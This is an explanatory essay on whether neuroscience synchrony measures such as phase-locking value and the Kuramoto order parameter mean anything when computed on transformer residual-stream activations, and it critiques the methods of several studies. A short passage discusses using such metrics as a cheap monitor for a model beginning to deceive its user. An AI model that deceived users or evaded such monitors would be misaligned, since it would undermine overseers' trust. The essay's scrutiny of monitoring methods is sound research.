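# Neural synchrony metrics in transformer layers: what they can and cannot reveal

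## Brain synchrony and the transformer's residual stream

Neural synchrony metrics are statistics that measure how closely two or more signals vary together. Neuroscientists developed them for recordings of brain activity, where rhythms in distant regions sometimes rise and fall together, and use them to study attention, epileptic seizures and anaesthesia. Since 2025, several groups have computed the same statistics, or similar ones, on the internal activity of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. The formulas are easy to apply to transformers, but it is much less clear whether the results mean the same thing as they do in brains. That depends on what each kind of recording contains.

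### What a brain recording contains

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electric potentials on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures tiny magnetic fields just outside the head. Both detect currents that flow in the long dendrites of cortical pyramidal neurons when those neurons receive input from other cells. One neuron's current is too weak to detect. In *The brain timewise*, Hari and Parkkonen (2015) estimate that a detectable signal requires tens of thousands of nearby neurons to be active in synchrony, partly because currents in opposite directions cancel. A visible rhythm at even one sensor therefore implies that a large local population is synchronized.

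Both methods resolve activity at the scale of milliseconds, which no other non-invasive method does, but they locate it poorly. EEG studies use 4 to 256 electrodes, and even with many electrodes, spatial resolution stays between 10 and 20 millimetres, according to the review *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*. Each source reaches many sensors almost at once, an effect called volume conduction, so every sensor registers a mixture of sources.

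Much of the signal the sensors record is rhythmic. An oscillation is a fluctuation that repeats at a roughly steady rate. Typical brain rhythms run at 10 to 20 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), so one cycle lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds. The phase of an oscillation is the signal's position in its cycle at a given moment, expressed as an angle. It is 0° at a peak, 180° in the trough, and 360° at the next peak. Phase doesn't depend on amplitude, so a weak rhythm and a strong one can have the same phase.

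If two channels (recorded signals, here from two sensors) both carry a 10 Hz rhythm and the second always runs 25 milliseconds behind the first, their phase difference is always a quarter of a cycle, or 90°. Neuroscientists call this perfect phase synchrony because the difference is constant, even though it isn't zero. The phase-locking value (PLV) measures how constant the difference is. Each moment's phase difference is represented by an arrow of length 1 pointing at that angle, and the PLV is the length of the average arrow over time. In this example the PLV is 1. If the second channel ran at 11 Hz instead, the phase difference would make a full turn every second, so the arrows would cancel and the PLV over any whole number of seconds would be 0.

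The order parameter R, which comes from the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto's model of coupled oscillators, averages across channels at one moment rather than across time. For the pair with the constant 90° lag, R is about 0.71, since two arrows at right angles partly cancel. The standard deviation of R over time is called metastability, M. M is 0 for that pair because R never changes.

### Why synchrony interests neuroscientists

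Hari and Parkkonen estimate that signals take between 3 and 300 milliseconds to cross from one hemisphere of the brain to the other, depending on the thickness of the fibre, while a 40 Hz rhythm completes a cycle in 25 milliseconds. If two distant regions hold a steady phase relation despite these delays, they may well be connected. In their review *Inferring Functional Neural Connectivity with Phase Synchronization Analysis*, Sun, Li and Tong (2012) note that phase measures can also detect links that are too weak for other measures, but they warn that noise, short recordings and volume conduction all distort the result.

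The neuroscientist Pascal Fries's communication-through-coherence hypothesis is an influential account of what synchrony might be for. Fries (2005), in *A mechanism for cognitive dynamics*, started from the fact that an oscillating group of neurons is alternately easy and hard to excite, so the effect of an input depends on when in the cycle it arrives. If a sender and a receiver keep the right phase relation, the sender's signals arrive when the receiver is easy to excite. The brain could then change which groups communicate by shifting their phases, without changing its wiring. Fries (2015), in *Rhythms for Cognition*, proposed that gamma rhythms (30–90 Hz) mostly carry signals from the senses upward and act fast enough to escape the inhibition that follows each burst, that alpha and beta rhythms (8–20 Hz) mostly exert top-down control, and that attention samples its objects at 7–8 Hz.

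The hypothesis is still in dispute. Attention raises gamma coherence between visual areas in monkeys, but it also changes firing rates, which can alter coherence on their own. Besosa, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination*, judge most of the evidence correlational. They point to experiments in which Schneider and colleagues used light to silence neurons in a receiving area. The coherence between sender and receiver survived, which suggests that it came from the incoming signals alone. Greenwood and Ward (2024), in *Attentional selection and communication through coherence*, built a computer model in which coherence helps attention select a stimulus. They found enough limits to this mechanism to conclude that communication might also cause coherence, or might do so instead. So even in the brain, for which researchers devised these metrics,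 a high value can reflect communication between two areas without causing it.

### What a transformer computes, and how to record it

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In GPT-2 small (2019), this vector has 768 coordinates, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the first state of the residual stream, a vector for each token to which every later block adds its output.

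The stream then goes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Only attention moves information between tokens. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head compares the current vector with the vectors at the same and earlier positions, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and brings over a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP is a small nonlinear network that works on each token separately. A normalisation step rescales the input to each block to a standard size. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

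Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out layer $l$ in four steps:

- $a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$
- $\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$
- $m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$
- $h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream on entry to the layer, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the layer's two writes, the vectors that its blocks add to the stream, so $h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$. Normalisation affects only the copy that enters a block, so the stream itself changes only by what the blocks add. The state after any layer therefore equals the starting vector plus the sum of all writes so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) breaks this sum down further into the writes of single attention heads. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more, multiplies it by an output matrix, and converts the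 result into a probability for every possible next token.

To record activations, a researcher runs a text through the model and saves the stream at successive layers. This gives a table with three axes: tokens, layers and coordinates. GPT-2-medium has 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates, so saving one state per layer for a 256-token text gives 256 × 24 × 1,024 numbers, or about 6.3 million. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) saved the stream twice per layer, once before each of the layer's two blocks. For Meta's 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 64 × 4,096 numbers per token.

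The values of one residual stream coordinate across tokens or layers form a sequence that looks like a jagged EEG trace when plotted. This sequence is the transformer's version of an EEG channel. However, the activations contain no phases, and neither tokens nor layers are measured in seconds.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference is time. Brain activity is continuous, and EEG equipment typically samples it 250 to 1,000 times a second, for minutes or hours. A brain rhythm has a frequency in hertz because membranes, synapses and nerve fibres take a certain time to respond. A transformer has no such time constants, so its activations are the same on a chip that is twice as fast. Frequencies therefore have to be in cycles per token or per layer, and there are few cycles to measure. Ten minutes of EEG at 500 samples a second gives 300,000 samples and 6,000 cycles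 of a 10 Hz rhythm. A text of 256 tokens gives 256 samples and, for a rhythm of 0.1 cycles per token, fewer than 26 cycles. Llama 3.1 8B gives only 64 samples along its layers.

Brains and transformers are also wired differently. Most brain areas that send signals to each other also receive signals back, and local loops of excitation and inhibition generate gamma rhythms. Within one pass through a transformer, information moves only up the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. Layer 20 can influence layer 5 only through the token the model emits, which becomes part of the next input. Kuramoto's model describes oscillators that pull on each other until they synchronize, but a transformer's layers have no such mutual pull. A coordinate can still rise and fall at regular intervals across the text, but no loop inside the pass sustains the rhythm.

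An EEG researcher has the sensor signals and must infer what produced them. Phase-locking is appealing largely because it can suggest connections that nobody can observe directly. Anyone with a transformer's weights already has the connections, since each attention head takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output through fixed matrices. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses those matrices to find pairs of components where the output directions of one line up with the input directions of the other far more than expected by chance, so a synchrony metric would add little if it only found those pairs again.

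However, knowing all of a model's weights is far from understanding how it works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. A measure of activity might help show what the wiring does on a particular input. Even there, the analogy with EEG is weaker than it looks, because a large swing in one coordinate of the stream does not guarantee that many components are acting together, whereas a strong EEG rhythm does guarantee this for thousands of cells. Fernando and Guitchounts call the coordinates "units" because they do not correspond to individual artificial neurons.

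The last difference is that a transformer is easier to perturb precisely than a brain. In most human EEG and MEG studies, researchers present a stimulus and record the response without intervening in the brain. Experimenters can perturb animal brains, as Schneider and colleagues did, but doing so tends to disturb more than the target. In a transformer, researchers can replace a single write and leave the rest of the stream intact, as *Beyond Importance* (2026) does to test what each block contributes. They can also repeat the same run, with and without the change, as often as they like.

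Csordás and colleagues did this with whole layers. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much the writes of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later writes a lot. The effect was much smaller in the second half, where skipping a layer had almost no effect on the computations for later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. Correlation is therefore not enough to show that layers are coupled. Two late layers could have nearly identical activations, and so a PLV close to 1, while neither depends much on what the other has written. This is hard to check in a brain, but in a transformer it takes two forward passes.

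### Who carried the measures over, and why

The researchers who brought these tools to transformers came largely from work on brains and dynamical systems. Fernando and Guitchounts proposed a "neuroscience of AI" that treats the residual stream as a system evolving from layer to layer, although they studied correlations and rotations rather than phase-locking. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, borrowed the order parameter and metastability directly and computed them for GPT-2-medium as it generated text. *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026) applies the same formulas to four layers of image networks and tracks R during training. Other researchers have looked for synchrony between two models in conversation. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) describes a transformer whose internal states are phases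 by design, so they don't need to be extracted afterwards.

Researchers can distinguish wakefulness from deep sleep or anaesthesia by measuring how varied and how coordinated brain activity is, without knowing what the person is thinking. This medical precedent is part of why Ugail and Howard hope to find similar measures for language models. They also see it as an advantage that such measures need few assumptions about how the network works inside.

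Tests of a model's outward behaviour can miss deception, which is one reason to examine its activations. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations, needs labelled examples of that property, and tracing a circuit takes much more work. R would be attractive for AI safety because it needs no labels or training and reduces a hundred channels to one number per token. If that number changed reliably whenever a model began to deceive its user, or just to reason differently, it would provide a warning that takes very little work to produce. Ugail and Howard don't claim that it does, and they leave open even whether their index is related to how well a model performs a task.

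The formulas return a number for any table of activations. Two layers can agree because the later one contains everything in the earlier one. Two coordinates can rise and fall together because the text has a comma every ten tokens, and a narrow enough filter will turn pure noise into smooth waves with well-defined phases. We therefore need to ask when a high PLV or a changing R is evidence about the model's computation, and when the same value would have appeared anyway.

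## Turning activations into phases

The PLV and the order parameter both need a phase for every channel at every moment. Outside special designs such as *Kuramoto Attention*, researchers have to construct these phases from the activations. This takes a few standard steps, and their choices in those steps largely determine what a synchrony measure can detect.

### From activations to angles

Ugail and Howard followed the usual EEG procedure. While GPT-2-medium wrote 256 tokens, they recorded the residual stream at the newest token after blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, and kept 32 randomly chosen coordinates from each block. This gave 128 channels of 256 values each. The procedure then runs as follows:

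1. Let one axis of the table serve as time. Here it is token position.
2. Subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Apply a band-pass filter, which keeps a chosen range of frequencies and suppresses the rest. Ugail and Howard kept 0.05 to 0.15 cycles per token, which means waves that repeat every 7 to 20 tokens.
4. Apply the Hilbert transform, which makes a second copy of the channel with every wave in it delayed by a quarter of a cycle.
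5. Combine the original and the copy, and read off an angle for each token.

For a filtered channel $x(t)$, the Hilbert transform is

$$\hat{x}(t) = \frac{1}{\pi}\,\text{p.v.}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{x(s)}{t-s}\,ds$$

where "p.v." (principal value) is the standard way to handle the point $s=t$, at which the fraction is infinite. In practice, software splits the series into sine waves, delays each by a quarter of its own cycle, and adds them up again. The original and the copy together form the analytic signal, which is one complex number per moment:

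$$z(t) = x(t) + i\,\hat{x}(t) = A(t)\,e^{i\theta(t)}$$

Here $A(t)$ is the amplitude and $\theta(t)$ is the phase. For example, the wave $x(t) = 3\cos(2\pi \cdot 0.1\,t)$ repeats every ten tokens. Its delayed copy is $3\sin(2\pi \cdot 0.1\,t)$, so the amplitude is always 3 and the phase advances by 36° per token.

Subtracting the mean matters because a large constant offset keeps the phase nearly constant. If a channel swings smoothly between 9 and 11, $z$ circles the point 10, so its angle stays within about 6° of zero. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the phase, because it scales $x$ and $\hat{x}$ equally. A band-pass filter removes any constant offset anyway, so the filter has by far the most influence on the result in this procedure.

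Filters also delay signals. Ugail and Howard cancelled the delay by running theirs along the text once forwards and once backwards. The phase at token 100 therefore depends partly on the tokens after it, and the Hilbert transform introduces the same dependence. This is harmless when analysing a finished text, but monitoring a model during generation would need a different method.

Token position gives the longest series of any axis, with hundreds of samples or more. But neighbouring samples are only loosely connected, because a layer's output at one token does not feed directly into the same layer's output at the next. A slow wave in one channel may therefore come mostly from the text, or from the periodic signals that many models use to encode position.

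### Noise has a phase too

The procedure does not check whether a channel contains a rhythm. Suppose a channel is just noise, made up of 256 independent random values. A filter that keeps only 0.05 to 0.15 cycles per token makes it look like a slightly irregular wave with a period of about 10 tokens, and the Hilbert transform gives that wave a phase that advances fairly steadily.

The procedure returns 256 phases for each channel, but only about 26 of them are independent, or one for every ten tokens. A series of 256 values breaks down into sine waves whose frequencies are 1/256 cycles per token apart. If we treat the filter as cutting off sharply, a band 0.10 cycles per token wide contains about 0.10 × 256 ≈ 26 of those waves. Each wave has one amplitude and one phase, so about 26 pairs of numbers determine the whole filtered channel.

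This matters when averaging phases, each represented as a unit arrow. The average of 256 independent, randomly pointing arrows has a typical length of 0.06, compared with 0.17 for 26 arrows. If 256 tokens provide only about 26 independent observations, someone who counts every token separately will mistake chance agreement for coupling.

As a simple check, Ugail and Howard recommend repeating the analysis with filters of 0.03–0.10 and 0.10–0.25 cycles per token to see whether the differences between their conditions survive. White noise has equal power at all frequencies, so these filters would turn it into waves with periods of roughly 15 tokens and 5 or 6 tokens. The period of this apparent rhythm changes with the filter, while a real rhythm would keep the same period in any band that included it.

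Neuroscientists have the same problem because brain recordings contain a lot of irregular activity. Its power falls roughly in proportion to 1/*f* as frequency rises, so there is some power in every band whether or not a rhythm is present. A real oscillation shows up as a narrow peak above this background. *Methodological considerations for studying neural oscillations* (Donoghue, Schaworonkow and Voytek, 2022) lists seven things to check. The first on its companion website, the Oscillation Methods Project, is whether there is an oscillation at all. *Novel cyclic homogeneous oscillation detection method* also requires at least two full cycles and autocorrelation, meaning that the signal resembles itself one period later.

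*Theta Synchrony Is Increased near Neural Populations That Are Active* applied such a check to electrodes inside the brain. It computed each electrode's power spectrum from 2 to 50 Hz, fitted a smooth curve to the background, and looked for peaks in what remained. This method avoided confusing irregular activity with rhythm and didn't require fixing a frequency band in advance.

The check changes the conclusions of real studies. Two EEG experiments in *Revisiting Post-stimulus Theta Activity* showed that a stimulus alters the irregular background, which can be mistaken for an increase in the theta rhythm. The well-known post-stimulus drop in alpha rhythm remained after the correction. *A Systematic Review of Aperiodic Neural Activity in Clinical Investigations* notes that background differences may explain earlier reports of an unusual theta/beta ratio in ADHD, but finds no answer that holds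 across disorders.

However, a phase can be informative even without a rhythm. Bats have no slow oscillation in the hippocampal formation, yet neurons there fire in step with irregular fluctuations of the local electric field. *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* gives this example, though it mainly argues against reading rhythms into irregular data. In an irregular signal, the phase indicates whether a fluctuation is high, low, rising or falling.

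A transformer channel without a spectral peak could still have useful phases, but calling it an oscillator would be wrong, and someone would have to show what its phases predict. Ugail and Howard chose their band to capture slow changes over a 256-token window, which is reasonable but isn't evidence of a peak.

### Depth as time

Along the depth axis, each state comes from the previous one, but the sequence is short. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts the range at 6 to about 100 layers and warns that ideas about long-run behaviour must be adapted for short runs. Llama 3.1 8B has 64 half-layer steps, so a band 0.10 cycles per step wide would leave about 6 independent phase samples.

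Fernando and Guitchounts studied this axis without a Hilbert transform. They fed 1,000 short Wikipedia passages to Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the stream at the last token of each. Across the passages, they correlated each coordinate's values at one half-layer with its values at the next. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. They were higher across an attention block than across an MLP block, which suggests that attention changes the stream less.

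The architecture should produce high correlations. If a write is independent of the stream it joins, and its variance across passages is $v$ times the stream's, the correlation between the states before and after the write is $1/\sqrt{1+v}$, which is above 0.8 when $v$ is below about 0.56. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) reports that whole layers are even more closely related, since a linear map can align adjacent layers almost perfectly and many layers can be removed with little loss.

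Fernando and Guitchounts' other result sounds more like a rhythm. For each coordinate, they plotted the activation $a_l$ at half-layer $l$ against its gradient $g_l$, the rate at which it was changing with depth. The points formed a curve that seemed to loop around. To count the loops, they took the direction in which the curve moved at each step and added up the changes of direction:

$$\theta_l = \text{atan2}(g_{l+1}-g_l,\; a_{l+1}-a_l), \qquad T = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sum_l \left(\theta_{l+1}-\theta_l\right)$$

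Each change of direction is measured the shorter way around the circle, and $T$ is the number of full turns. The average was 10.74 turns per coordinate, compared with about 0 when the order of the layers was shuffled 1,000 times for each coordinate. The paper describes the loops as reminiscent of unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating paths that a system leaves when slightly disturbed.

But any fluctuating signal circulates when plotted against its own gradient. With the activation on the horizontal axis and its gradient on the vertical axis, the curve moves right when the gradient is positive and left when it is negative. A smooth wave that goes up and down ten times makes ten clockwise loops. Even a signal that is neither periodic nor smooth circulates, such as a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random step. If the steps are Gaussian and of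 equal typical size, and each gradient is calculated from the two neighbouring values, the curve turns by an average of $1/(4\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.18, of a full circle per step. A series of 64 points has 62 changes of direction, which gives about 11 turns, almost exactly the number Fernando and Guitchounts measured.

The explanation for the shuffled data's zero depends on whether the gradients were recalculated after shuffling, which the paper doesn't specify. If they were, the shuffled series would still circulate, and faster. Under similar assumptions (independent Gaussian values, with gradients from neighbours), it would turn about 15 times. We would expect an average near zero if each activation kept its old gradient and the pairs moved together. In that case, the shuffle broke the link between the gradient and the next activation, which exists in any ordered series. The comparison then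 shows that the layers have an order, and a random walk would have passed the same test.

A periodic orbit over depth is also doubtful in a transformer because each layer has its own weights. A pendulum repeats its motion because the same law applies each time it returns to the same state, but a stream that returned at layer 20 to its state at layer 10 would meet different weights and would not go on to repeat the same path. Farid found no study that tests for periodic orbits over depth and gives them a question mark in a table of concepts from dynamics. Fernando and Guitchounts kept the correlations in their 2025 conference abstract but left out the rotations, perhaps only to save space.

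*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) instead studies rotation through each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input alters its output. If this matrix has complex eigenvalues, the layer rotates some small changes. This avoids the problem with gradients, but large random matrices also have mostly complex eigenvalues, so the amount of rotation needs a baseline too.

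A frequency analysis across layers can still be useful if it doesn't depend on a rhythm. In *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026) compared the same word used literally and metaphorically, as when a weight crushed a box or news crushed someone's hopes. They reduced the word's residual stream to one number per layer by projecting it onto the direction that best separated the two uses. They then applied a wavelet transform, which measures how much a signal varies at short and long scales around each layer.

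Metaphors spread this variation over more scales somewhere in the early to middle layers of all five models that Chakrabarti and colleagues tested, which had 12 to 36 layers. They always compared two series of equal length from the same model, so the shortness of the series affected both equally. The difference was small. In GPT-2-medium, it averaged 0.017 over the relevant layers, on a measure that ranged from 2.2 to 3.1. They also chose the direction using the same 25 sentence pairs that they tested, but when they re-estimated the direction from 200 pairs of natural sentences, the effect appeared in a similar range of layers.

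### Training epochs as time

In *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Quang, Ugail and colleagues used training as the time axis. They trained nine combinations of image network and dataset, each with a single random seed. After every epoch (a full pass through the training data), they ran a batch of test images through the network and averaged the activations at each of four layers into one number. Each run produced four channels of 25 to 58 values, one per epoch. Only one of the nine combinations used a transformer, a pretrained Vision Transformer.

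They computed R and M from the Hilbert phases of these four series without describing any detrending or band-pass filtering first. This is a serious problem because layer averages tend to drift as a network learns, and drift alone produces phases. The usual software treats a series as if its end joined its beginning, so a straight rising line becomes one period of a sawtooth wave, and its phase makes almost a full turn over the run. Four layers whose averages rose steadily, even at very different rates, would have identical phases and an R of 1.

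An offset would have a similar effect. In networks whose activations can't be negative, the layer averages are always positive, so all four phases stay close to zero unless someone subtracts the mean first. The published values of M, which average between 0.04 and 0.10 per run, fit either explanation. Four independent phases spread evenly around the circle would give about 0.22. The short series also lowers M somewhat, but the phases probably stayed in a fairly fixed arrangement for most of training. "Phase" here seems to mean only how far along its drift each layer is.

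Quang and colleagues' clearest finding came from a different measure, the Hurst exponent, which describes how long fluctuations persist. A score based on it separated networks trained on CIFAR-10 (ten image categories) from those trained on CIFAR-100 (a hundred). But they trained no architecture on both datasets, and the CIFAR-10 runs lasted 25 to 38 epochs while the CIFAR-100 runs lasted 55 to 58. The difference in series length might therefore explain some or all of the gap. They acknowledge that estimating the exponent normally requires hundreds or thousands of points.

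They also suggest that an index combining this score with M might show early that training is about to level off. In one network, DenseNet-121, the index with a threshold of 0.30 became steady at epoch 15, seven epochs before accuracy stopped improving. With a threshold of 0.25, it became steady at epoch 24, two epochs after accuracy had stopped improving.

Training can have a real rhythm, but on a much shorter scale. When the learning rate is high relative to the curvature of the loss, each step overshoots the bottom of a valley and the next step comes back. Farid trained a one-block transformer in this regime and found that its loss rose and fell on alternate steps. With the slow trend removed, the spectrum had a clear peak at half a cycle per step, which is the kind of evidence neuroscientists ask for. Recording once per epoch would miss this rhythm, because an epoch contains about 98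 steps at Quang and colleagues' batch size.

### Imposing a known rhythm

Another way to make sure that a frequency is meaningful is to build it into the input. Ding and colleagues recorded brain activity while listeners heard one-syllable words at four per second. Every two words formed a phrase and every four formed a sentence, so phrases arrived at 2 Hz and sentences at 1 Hz. Brain activity at those rates suggests that the listener is grouping the words. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (An, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to six language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1.

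They joined four-word English sentences, or four-syllable Chinese ones, into a continuous text. They took one value per word or syllable from each neuron inside the MLP block, rather than from coordinates of the residual stream. A model has no clock, so they set the rate at 4 Hz by convention. At that rate, 1 Hz means once per sentence and 2 Hz means once per phrase. The 2 Hz component is a neuron's total activation on odd-numbered words minus its total on even-numbered words.

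This also shows how a neuron could pass the test without representing phrases. If every phrase consists of an adjective and a noun, a neuron that responds to nouns will have a strong 2 Hz component. An and colleagues first compared each neuron with 1,000 random reorderings of its activations, and the neurons that passed were spread almost evenly over all layers. They therefore added a control text with the words scrambled within each sentence. They kept only neurons whose difference in response between the real and scrambled texts was at least two standard deviations above the average difference.

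These neurons followed a clearer pattern and were most common in the early layers of Gemma, the middle layers of GPT-2 and the later layers of Llama. They made up as much as 27% of a layer in Gemma but at most 4.5% in Llama 3.1. A cut-off relative to the average will always select some neurons (about 2% if the differences follow a bell curve), so their concentration in particular layers is better evidence than their existence. Scrambling removes the regular alternation of word types along with the phrases, so the method can't fully separate grammar from vocabulary.

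An and colleagues used phase only for the brain. They recorded from electrodes in 26 people and measured how consistent the phase at each frequency was from one trial to the next. A person's response varies between trials, so consistency shows that the brain is following the speech. A transformer given the same text twice produces the same activations, so this measure would always be 1.

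## Phase-locking between layers that share one stream

With a phase for every channel at every token, we can measure how steadily two channels keep step. For channels $x$ and $y$ with phases $\theta_x$ and $\theta_y$ at $N$ moments, the phase-locking value is

$$\text{PLV} = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} e^{i(\theta_x(t)-\theta_y(t))}\right|$$

Each term is one of the unit arrows described earlier. When Lachaux and colleagues introduced the measure in 1999, they averaged over repeated trials instead of over time. *Frequency-specific coupling in fronto-parieto-occipital cortical circuits underlie active tactile discrimination* follows their definition and takes the phase difference between two brain regions at one fixed moment in every trial. In a transformer, the trials would be different texts and the fixed moment would be a token position, so a researcher could collect thousands of independent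 observations. A monitor evaluating one conversation has only one text and therefore far fewer observations.

### What unrelated channels produce by chance

Two unrelated channels almost always have a PLV above 0, because a finite number of random arrows almost never cancel exactly. Suppose that $n$ phase differences are independent and equally likely to point in any direction. The squared length of their sum has one term for every pair of arrows, including each arrow paired with itself. The $n$ self-pairs contribute 1 each, and the other pairs contribute 0 on average. Dividing by $n^2$ gives an average squared PLV of exactly $1/n$.

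The average PLV itself takes one more step. When $n$ is not too small, the horizontal and vertical parts of the mean arrow are each roughly normal with variance $1/(2n)$. The length of such an arrow follows a Rayleigh distribution, which has the mean

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{4n}} \approx \frac{0.886}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This gives the 0.17 mentioned earlier for 26 independent samples, and 0.055 for 256.

Counting every token as independent has an even larger effect on significance tests. The probability that unrelated channels reach a given PLV is roughly $e^{-n\,\text{PLV}^2}$. For a PLV of 0.30, that is about one in ten with 26 samples, but less than one in a billion with 256. García-Prieto, Bajo and Pereda (2017, *Efficient Computation of Functional Brain Networks*) built a more exact version of this test into their software for real-time brain analysis because generating surrogate data would take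 too long. They acknowledge that consecutive phases don't fully meet the test's assumption of independence.

We can also subtract the bias. *Quantifying Neural Oscillatory Synchronization* estimates the true squared PLV as $(n\,\text{PLV}^2-1)/(n-1)$. With $n = 26$ samples, this lowers a PLV of 0.30 to 0.23, but with 256 samples the PLV hardly changes. The correction therefore depends on counting the samples correctly.

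Comparing many pairs raises the threshold for significance further. The 128 channels in Ugail and Howard's recording form 8,128 pairs, and with 26 samples each, a single pair would need a PLV of about two thirds to be significant after a standard correction for that many tests. But two transformer layers can easily exceed this value without interacting.

### How mixing produces phase-locking

EEG researchers know the problem as volume conduction. With two sources $s_1$ and $s_2$, two sensors record the weighted sums

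$$x = a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2, \qquad y = b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2$$

The weights depend on the tissue and on where the sensors are. Because $x$ and $y$ share both sources, they can rise and fall together even if $s_1$ and $s_2$ are unrelated.

If the signals are Gaussian and have a correlation $\rho$ at zero lag, this produces

$$\text{PLV} = \frac{\pi}{4}\,\rho\;{}_2F_1\!\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12;2;\rho^2\right) = \frac{\pi}{4}\,\rho\left(1+\frac{\rho^2}{8}+\frac{3\rho^4}{64}+\dots\right)$$

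where ${}_2F_1$ is the hypergeometric function, a standard infinite series. The PLV is 0 when $\rho$ is 0, 1 when $\rho$ is 1, and somewhat below $\rho$ in between.

Palva, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ghost interactions in MEG/EEG source space*, simulated mixing between two signals by adding to each a copy of the other, scaled by a factor $m$. If the sources are independent and equally strong, the mixed signals have a correlation of $2m/(1+m^2)$. For $m=0.4$, one of the values used in the paper, the correlation is 0.69 and the calculated PLV is 0.58. Palva and colleagues also simulated 169 unrelated sources on a grid, each leaking into its neighbours, and the strongest PLVs were all between sources close enough to mix.

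Mixing also makes results misleadingly repeatable. In *Towards precision EEG connectomics*, Graff, Rai and colleagues (2026) recorded 25 parent–child pairs over four sessions, then used a model of each person's head to simulate brain activity with no connections. The PLV depended strongly on head geometry. A person's head has the same shape in every session, so some of the consistency in their PLVs comes from head shape rather than from connections in the brain.

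### The skip connection as a mixing matrix

A transformer mixes signals by design, because each block adds its output to the same stream. A skip connection carries the stream past each block unchanged.

The stream before and after a block can appear tightly locked even when the block's write is independent of the stream. For example, if one coordinate of the stream has a standard deviation of 1 in the chosen frequency band and an independent write has a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance after the write is $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. By the formula used earlier for Fernando and Guitchounts's layer correlations, the correlation between the coordinate before and after the write is $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.89$. If both signals are Gaussian, the PLV is about 0.81.

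The same calculation extends to layers further apart. Suppose that the combined writes of each layer are independent of the stream and have half its current standard deviation:

| Layers apart | Correlation | PLV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

These values are calculated for an idealised stream. Plotted as a matrix, they would look like a network with strong coupling between neighbouring layers and weak coupling between distant ones, although no layer in the example responds to any other. Graff and colleagues consider a similar pattern in EEG a warning sign, because volume conduction most inflates the connections between nearby regions.

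A real block responds to the stream, and its response can raise or lower the PLV. Suppose the block removes half of the coordinate's existing value and adds the same independent part as before. The correlation drops to 0.71 and the PLV to 0.60. The PLV is lower than in the first example, even though this block depends on its input and that one did not. A high PLV between layers may therefore mean only that the blocks between them changed the stream very little.

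Comparing two conditions, such as honest and deceptive answers, does not reliably cancel the effect of the skip connection, because that effect can differ between them. Palva and colleagues make the same point about brain data, where a change in signal-to-noise ratio alone changes the number of false positives. In our example, if the write's standard deviation fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in one condition, the PLV would rise from 0.81 to 0.86. A researcher could mistake this rise for stronger coupling, even though the only change is that the block writes less.

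### Measures that ignore zero lag

Neuroscientists' main defence against volume conduction is to discard everything that happens at zero lag. Three such measures are in wide use. They all start from the phase difference $\Delta = \theta_x - \theta_y$, and two of them also use the amplitudes $A_x$ and $A_y$. With angle brackets for an average over time, they are:

- Imaginary coherency (Nolte and colleagues, 2004): $\displaystyle \text{ImC} = \frac{\langle A_x A_y \sin\Delta\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle A_x^2\rangle\langle A_y^2\rangle}}$
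- Phase lag index (Stam and colleagues, 2007): $\displaystyle \text{PLI} = \left|\langle \text{sign}(\sin\Delta)\rangle\right|$
- Weighted phase lag index (Vinck and colleagues, 2011): $\displaystyle \text{wPLI} = \frac{\left|\langle A_x A_y \sin\Delta\rangle\right|}{\langle A_x A_y |\sin\Delta|\rangle}$

Replacing $\sin\Delta$ with $e^{i\Delta}$ in the first formula gives a complex number called coherency. Its magnitude, coherence, is similar to the PLV but gives more weight to moments of high amplitude. ImC keeps only the part of coherency that comes from a lag. If one channel follows the other by a constant lag, the magnitude of ImC is 1 when the lag is 90° but 0.09 when it is 5°, although the PLV is 1 in both cases.

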